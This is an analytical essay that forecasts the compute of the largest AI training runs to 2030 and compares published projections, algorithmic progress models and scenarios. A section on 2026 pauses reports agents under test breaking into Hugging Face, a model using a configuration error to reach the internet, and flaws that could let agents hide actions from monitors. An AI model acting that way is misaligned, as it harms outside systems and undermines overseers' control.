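The central run would have used 760,000 H100-equivalents at 40% utilisation. OpenAI's capacity suggests a run of similar size. If the company was growing from 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 to about 7 million at the end of 2026, it had around 3.5 million in mid-2026, and a quarter of those would perform 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days.

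The outer columns combine two low assumptions or two high ones. If the errors in the two components are unrelated, such combinations are unlikely, and the range narrows to roughly 2.9 to 5.0 OOMs. Most of the remaining range comes from uncertainty about algorithmic progress. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) provides another estimate of the algorithmic rate, based on the length of software tasks that models can finish. Its central estimate of 3.5x a year, which includes post-training, is close to the 3x used here, but the 95% interval runs from 2x to 37x.

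Two choices each change the central total by about 0.3 OOM. Starting the algorithmic count in August 2022, when GPT-4 finished training, would raise the total to 4.2. The total would fall to about 3.6 if half of the largest run's compute went to reinforcement learning and the efficiency gain applies only to pretraining. The total describes the largest run, and the best model may have used much less compute, as GPT-5 probably did.

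### How the 2024 projection is doing

Aschenbrenner projected 3 to 6 OOMs by the end of 2027, with a best guess of 5. The central total for the end of 2026, 3.9, is already within that range. Another 0.5 OOM from each component in 2027 would bring it to 4.9, close to his best guess. If each component grew by only 0.3 OOM, the low total would reach 3.1, just inside the range.

Part of this success comes from a longer period than he stated, because GPT-4's release and the end of 2027 are 4.75 years apart, not four. The central total also relies on growth rates close to the ones he extrapolated, so its agreement with his answer is partly circular. The independent evidence is that companies built the clusters he expected for 2024 and 2026, and that at least one run had passed GPT-4 by more than an OOM by mid-2025. No developer has confirmed a run 2 OOMs above GPT-4, although several now have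 the chips for one.

A public audit of the essay, using data up to June 2025, found investment, chip production and electricity use close to the projected path. Grok 3 was about a third of an OOM above the projected training compute, while recent OpenAI and Anthropic models were a third to a half of an OOM below it. The audit also found AI revenue several months behind the projection, though revenue has since grown much faster.

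On this evidence, the range will probably hold, and 5 OOMs is a reasonable guess for the largest run. The projection is weaker as a description of the models people use, because developers found cheaper ways to improve them than adding an OOM of pretraining, and the projected total leaves out those gains.

### Forecasts of the largest run

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) supplied the hardware estimates for AI 2027, a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research during 2027. Dean multiplied growth in chip efficiency (1.35x a year) by growth in chip production (1.65x a year) to estimate that the world's stock of AI compute grows 2.25x a year. The leading company's share of that stock rises 1.5x a year, so its compute grows 3.4x a year. The scenario's training runs reach 10²⁷ FLOP by May 2025, 4 × 10²⁷ by February 2026 and 2 × 10²⁸ by March 2027. Two further rounds of post-training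 add 10²⁸ FLOP each by the end of 2027.

Dean's forecast has been too low for chips and too high for training runs. He expected 18 million H100-equivalents worldwide at the end of 2025, and chipmakers had sold about 20 million. But the largest known run in May 2025, Grok 3, used less than half of the 10²⁷ FLOP he forecast. He assumed that the leading company spends 40% of its compute on training runs, whereas OpenAI's final runs took about 7% of its compute spending in 2024. The two figures are not fully comparable, since his could include runs that never led to a product, but the gap is large enough to explain why training runs were smaller than he forecast even with more chips than he expected.

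In *Slowdown After 2028*, Nesov started from the training systems. GPT-4's cluster had a peak of about 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, and he expected OpenAI's Abilene site to have 1.1 × 10²¹ in 2026, growth of 3.55x a year. He estimated that the cost of the largest system grew 2.35x a year between 2024 and 2026. Continuing that trend to 2028 would mean a $140 billion system, which he thought borderline plausible, and a training run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Continuing it to 2030 would mean a $770 billion system, which he thought nobody would pay for unless AI had become far more capable. Once spending stops rising, growth comes only from better chips and falls to 1.4x a year. At that pace, repeating the 2,000-fold increase of 2022 to 2028 would take until about 2050.

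Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projects that training compute will keep growing 4x to 5x a year and that the largest models of 2030 will use 10²⁹ FLOP, 1,000 times the compute of the leading models of September 2025. The two figures are consistent only if those leading models used about 10²⁶ FLOP. A thousandfold increase over Grok 4 would give 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

The next table sets these forecasts beside three that earlier sections introduced. OOMs above GPT-4 are in brackets.

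| Forecast | Assumed growth | Largest run in 2027 or 2028 (FLOP) | Largest run in 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Situational Awareness*, 2024 | Compute 3.2x a year | 2 × 10²⁸ in 2028 (3.0) | 2 × 10²⁹ (4.0) |
| Epoch AI's study of limits, 2024 | Compute 4x a year | – | 2 × 10²⁹ (4.0) |
| Dean, 2025 | Leading company's compute 3.4x a year | 4 × 10²⁸ at the end of 2027 (3.3) | – |
| *Slowdown After 2028*, 2025 | Compute 3.55x a year, then 1.4x | 5 × 10²⁸ in 2028 (3.4) | 1 × 10²⁹ (3.7) |
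| Epoch AI and EPRI, 2025 | Power 2.2x to 2.9x a year | – | 5 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10²⁹ (3.4–4.0) |
| Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, 2025 | Compute 4x to 5x a year | – | 1 × 10²⁹ (3.7) |

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) forecasts a growth rate for hardware, 3.75x a year, rather than the size of a particular run. Applied to Grok 4, that rate would give about 7 × 10²⁹ FLOP at the end of 2030, or 4.5 OOMs. This is the highest figure of the group, and the calculation doesn't account for any limits on power or chips.

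Nesov's forecast of a slowdown and Epoch AI's forecast of steady growth both reach 10²⁹ FLOP, but by different routes. Working back from 2030 at 4.5x a year puts Epoch AI's largest run of 2028 at 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, a tenth of Nesov's figure. They disagree about whether spending on the largest training system can continue to more than double each year after 2028. Nesov assumed it could not unless AI became a transformative commercial success. Epoch AI called investment the largest uncertainty but expected revenue to justify it. Dean also expected a slowdown, but because AI would have used up the spare capacity in TSMC's factories after 2027, and chip production would then grow 1.25x a year instead of 1.65x.

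For 2030, the growth rate after the slowdown matters less than when the slowdown starts. A commenter on Nesov's post argued for growth of 1.56x a year instead of 1.4x, because factories would keep expanding. The difference is 0.1 OOM over two years, though it would reach 1 OOM over the 22 years to 2050. Another commenter expected chips to get cheaper as Nvidia's profit margins shrank, cutting the cost of a data centre by 30% to 60%. That would be a one-time gain of 0.15 to 0.4 OOM.

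### If compute slows, algorithms may slow too

Adding the two components is safe for past years, because both gains have already happened. A forecast that slows one but not the other needs more care, because researchers find better training methods by running experiments, which use the same chips as training.

Whitfill and colleagues model this link with a standard equation from the economics of research. If A is algorithmic efficiency and E is the compute spent on experiments, then:

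dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here λ measures how much more progress comes from extra experiments, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as methods improve. With a fixed amount of experimental compute, the growth rate of A falls over time. If experimental compute grows steadily, A eventually grows at λ/β times the rate of compute. An earlier estimate for OpenAI puts λ/β at about 0.95, so if experimental compute grew by 0.5 OOM a year, algorithms would add 0.48 OOM a year. If it grew by 0.25 OOM a year, they would add 0.24.

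They then connect effective compute to METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for the software tasks that a model completes half of the time. They estimate that ten times the effective compute makes the horizon 2.8 times longer. Since training and experimental compute have grown together, halving the growth of both halves the growth of the horizon. If researchers are counted as a separate input, with OpenAI's staff growing 1.6x a year, the horizon's growth falls by about 45% instead of 50%.

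If spending follows OpenAI's own projection, in which growth slows from about 2028, a model with a one-month time horizon is forecast to arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. The forecast dates already look too late, because they rely on data in which horizons doubled every seven months, and METR's January 2026 update found that they had doubled about every three months since 2024. The lengths of the delays are more useful than the dates, though they also depend on the older trend.

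The evidence for the model is thin. Compute and time horizons both rose along nearly straight lines from 2018 to 2025, so we can't tell from those trends whether one caused the other. As a check, the team compared models of different sizes within Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 families. Horizons rose with compute at a similar rate in both, with some levelling off at the top. However, the team estimated most of those horizons from scores on other tests rather than on METR's tasks. If the levelling off is real, the delays get longer, from two years to seven for a one-week horizon.

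Whitfill and colleagues think algorithmic progress would adjust to slower compute growth within months. A commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* guessed that, even if companies stopped adding chips and staff, the rate of progress would take two or three years to halve, because researchers would learn to use what they had more carefully. I think the slower adjustment is probably a reasonable planning assumption only for a gradual slowdown, since a company that is cutting costs also loses people.

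### What AI adds to AI research

The equation above leaves out research done by AI systems. If models can do more of the work, algorithmic progress could speed up while compute growth slows. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask how strong this effect would have to be for AI progress to keep accelerating with no growth in staff or chips. Parker Whitfill co-wrote both papers, which differ mainly on whether AI labour can relieve the shortage of compute.

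Their test multiplies three quantities, and the acceleration sustains itself if the product exceeds 1:

- the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort
- the increase in research effort from a more capable model
- the increase in capability from better algorithms

They take the first to be 1 because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so each tenfold gain in efficiency has needed a tenfold increase in effort to keep the pace steady.

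They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale built from test scores. Their figures imply that a tenfold efficiency gain adds about 15 points. Those 15 points would have to multiply research productivity by ten, or roughly 15% a point. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that productivity has actually risen by about 9% a point since coding agents launched. At that rate, 15 points multiply productivity by 3.6, so the rest still has to come from people and chips.

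In this model, even a loop too weak to sustain itself, at about 0.6 of the threshold, would in the long run more than double the algorithmic growth that rising staff and compute produce on their own, if nothing else limits growth. Nobody can check this against 2026, because measuring algorithmic efficiency requires knowing the training compute of new models.

The 9% comes from engineers' reports of their own productivity, which differ widely. In a METR survey, technical workers reported working 1.4 to 2 times as fast with AI. Anthropic's document on its Claude Mythos Preview model gave a figure of roughly four times. Anthropic also reported that its engineers merged eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but lines of code are a poor measure of research. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents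 had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is getting stronger and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

Their paper also explains why an acceleration might be brief. Suppose training needs two processes, and AI reduces the compute required for only one of them. As that process comes to need almost no compute, the other accounts for nearly all of the total, and further progress stalls until AI can improve that one as well. Models do best on problems with a quick automatic check, such as making code run faster. They beat people who had 8 to 40 hours on some of these problems, yet they often fail at complex debugging. A new network design takes longer to verify because someone has to train it.

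The answer therefore depends on how much AI models doing research can reduce the need for experiments. A model that chooses experiments carefully might need fewer of them, but if it only proposes more ideas to test, compute remains the limit. Whitfill and an economist colleague tried to estimate this from historical spending, but their results were inconclusive. Research automation is a good reason to raise the upper end of a forecast to 2030, but not yet a reason to change the central rate of 3x a year.

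### Whether the 2026 pauses slowed anything down

Developers can also slow down on purpose. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes the company as saying it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling". Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold longer, while smaller training runs and other research continued. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, less than six weeks after linking the attack to its own agents.

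A second pause followed in September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI resumed training its most advanced models on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reported that the pause had lasted 11 days. Anthropic said in August that it had paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

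Together, the two interruptions delayed OpenAI's largest run by about 50 days at most. With compute growing by 0.5 OOM a year, that delay amounts to at most about 0.07 OOM of growth, far less than the error in any estimate of a training run's compute. The lasting effect is smaller still, because builders kept adding chips during the pauses and a delayed run can use them. Anthropic was still short of compute in the third quarter, even though it paused during that quarter. The pauses delayed particular runs, but there is no sign that they slowed the growth of compute.

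The new safeguards may slow progress more than the lost days. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes extra compute equal to about 20% of what the monitored models use, according to Profile.ru's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности*. If all of a developer's work carried this overhead, the compute left for that work would fall by 0.08 OOM. OpenAI also said that its new security standards had been very costly and had delayed frontier research. For a time it stopped its best models from running code in research clusters, which is how AI might speed up algorithmic progress.

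More interruptions are likely. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reported further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this. A year-long pause would remove 0.5 OOM from the largest training run at the time, but most of that would be recovered by 2030 if data centre construction had continued. Restraint would lower the count for 2030 only if it capped the size of training runs or made companies cancel data centres.

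### Three paths to 2030

The scenarios below all start from the central total for the end of 2026. Each later column shows the OOMs added that year, with the running total in bold.

| | End of 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend continues: physical | 2.1 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Trend continues: algorithms | 1.8 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| **Total** | **3.9** | **4.9** | **5.9** | **6.9** | **7.9** |
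| Slowdown from 2028: physical | 2.1 | +0.5 | +0.3 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Slowdown from 2028: algorithms | 1.8 | +0.5 | +0.4 | +0.3 | +0.2 |
| **Total** | **3.9** | **4.9** | **5.6** | **6.1** | **6.5** |
| Early investment fall: physical | 2.1 | +0.4 | +0.2 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Early investment fall: algorithms | 1.8 | +0.5 | +0.3 | +0.2 | +0.1 |
| **Total** | **3.9** | **4.8** | **5.3** | **5.6** | **5.8** |

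If the trend continues, the largest training run of 2030 will use about 2.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP, slightly more than the 2 × 10²⁹ that Epoch AI said in 2024 would be feasible. Once the leading developers had taken most of the world's AI chips, capital spending would have to keep at least doubling each year. The run would also need far more good text than now exists.

In the slowdown, capital spending stops growing at the start of 2028, and the largest run then grows only as fast as the world's stock of chips. That is still faster than Nesov's 1.4x a year (0.15 OOM), because a flat budget adds new chips every year while the old ones keep working. Algorithmic progress takes three years to fall to less than half its old rate, a compromise between the quick adjustment in Whitfill and colleagues' model and the slower one its critics would expect. The largest run of 2030 uses 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP, below every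 published forecast in the earlier table, mainly because several of those forecasts assume larger runs by 2028.

In the third path, investors lose confidence in mid-2027 and capital spending halves. New capacity keeps arriving into 2028 under contracts already signed, so the effects are delayed. Developers short of cash also hire fewer researchers and run fewer experiments. By the end of 2030, the largest run is only 0.8 OOM above its 2026 level.

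The three totals for the end of 2028 differ by 0.6 OOM, because companies have already ordered much of the hardware that will be running by then. This spread is much smaller than the uncertainty about today's count. By the end of 2030, the gap between the highest and lowest paths is 2.1 OOMs, of which 1.2 comes from physical compute and 0.9 from algorithms.

The algorithmic part of that gap exists only because the scenarios assume that algorithmic progress slows along with compute growth. If algorithms kept improving 3x a year, the 2030 total would be 7.1 OOMs instead of 6.5 in the slowdown scenario, and 6.7 instead of 5.8 in the investment-fall scenario. Research automation could raise the totals further. If AI doubled the rate of algorithmic progress from 2028 in the slowdown scenario, the 2030 total would be 7.4 OOMs, closing about two-thirds of the gap with the trend.
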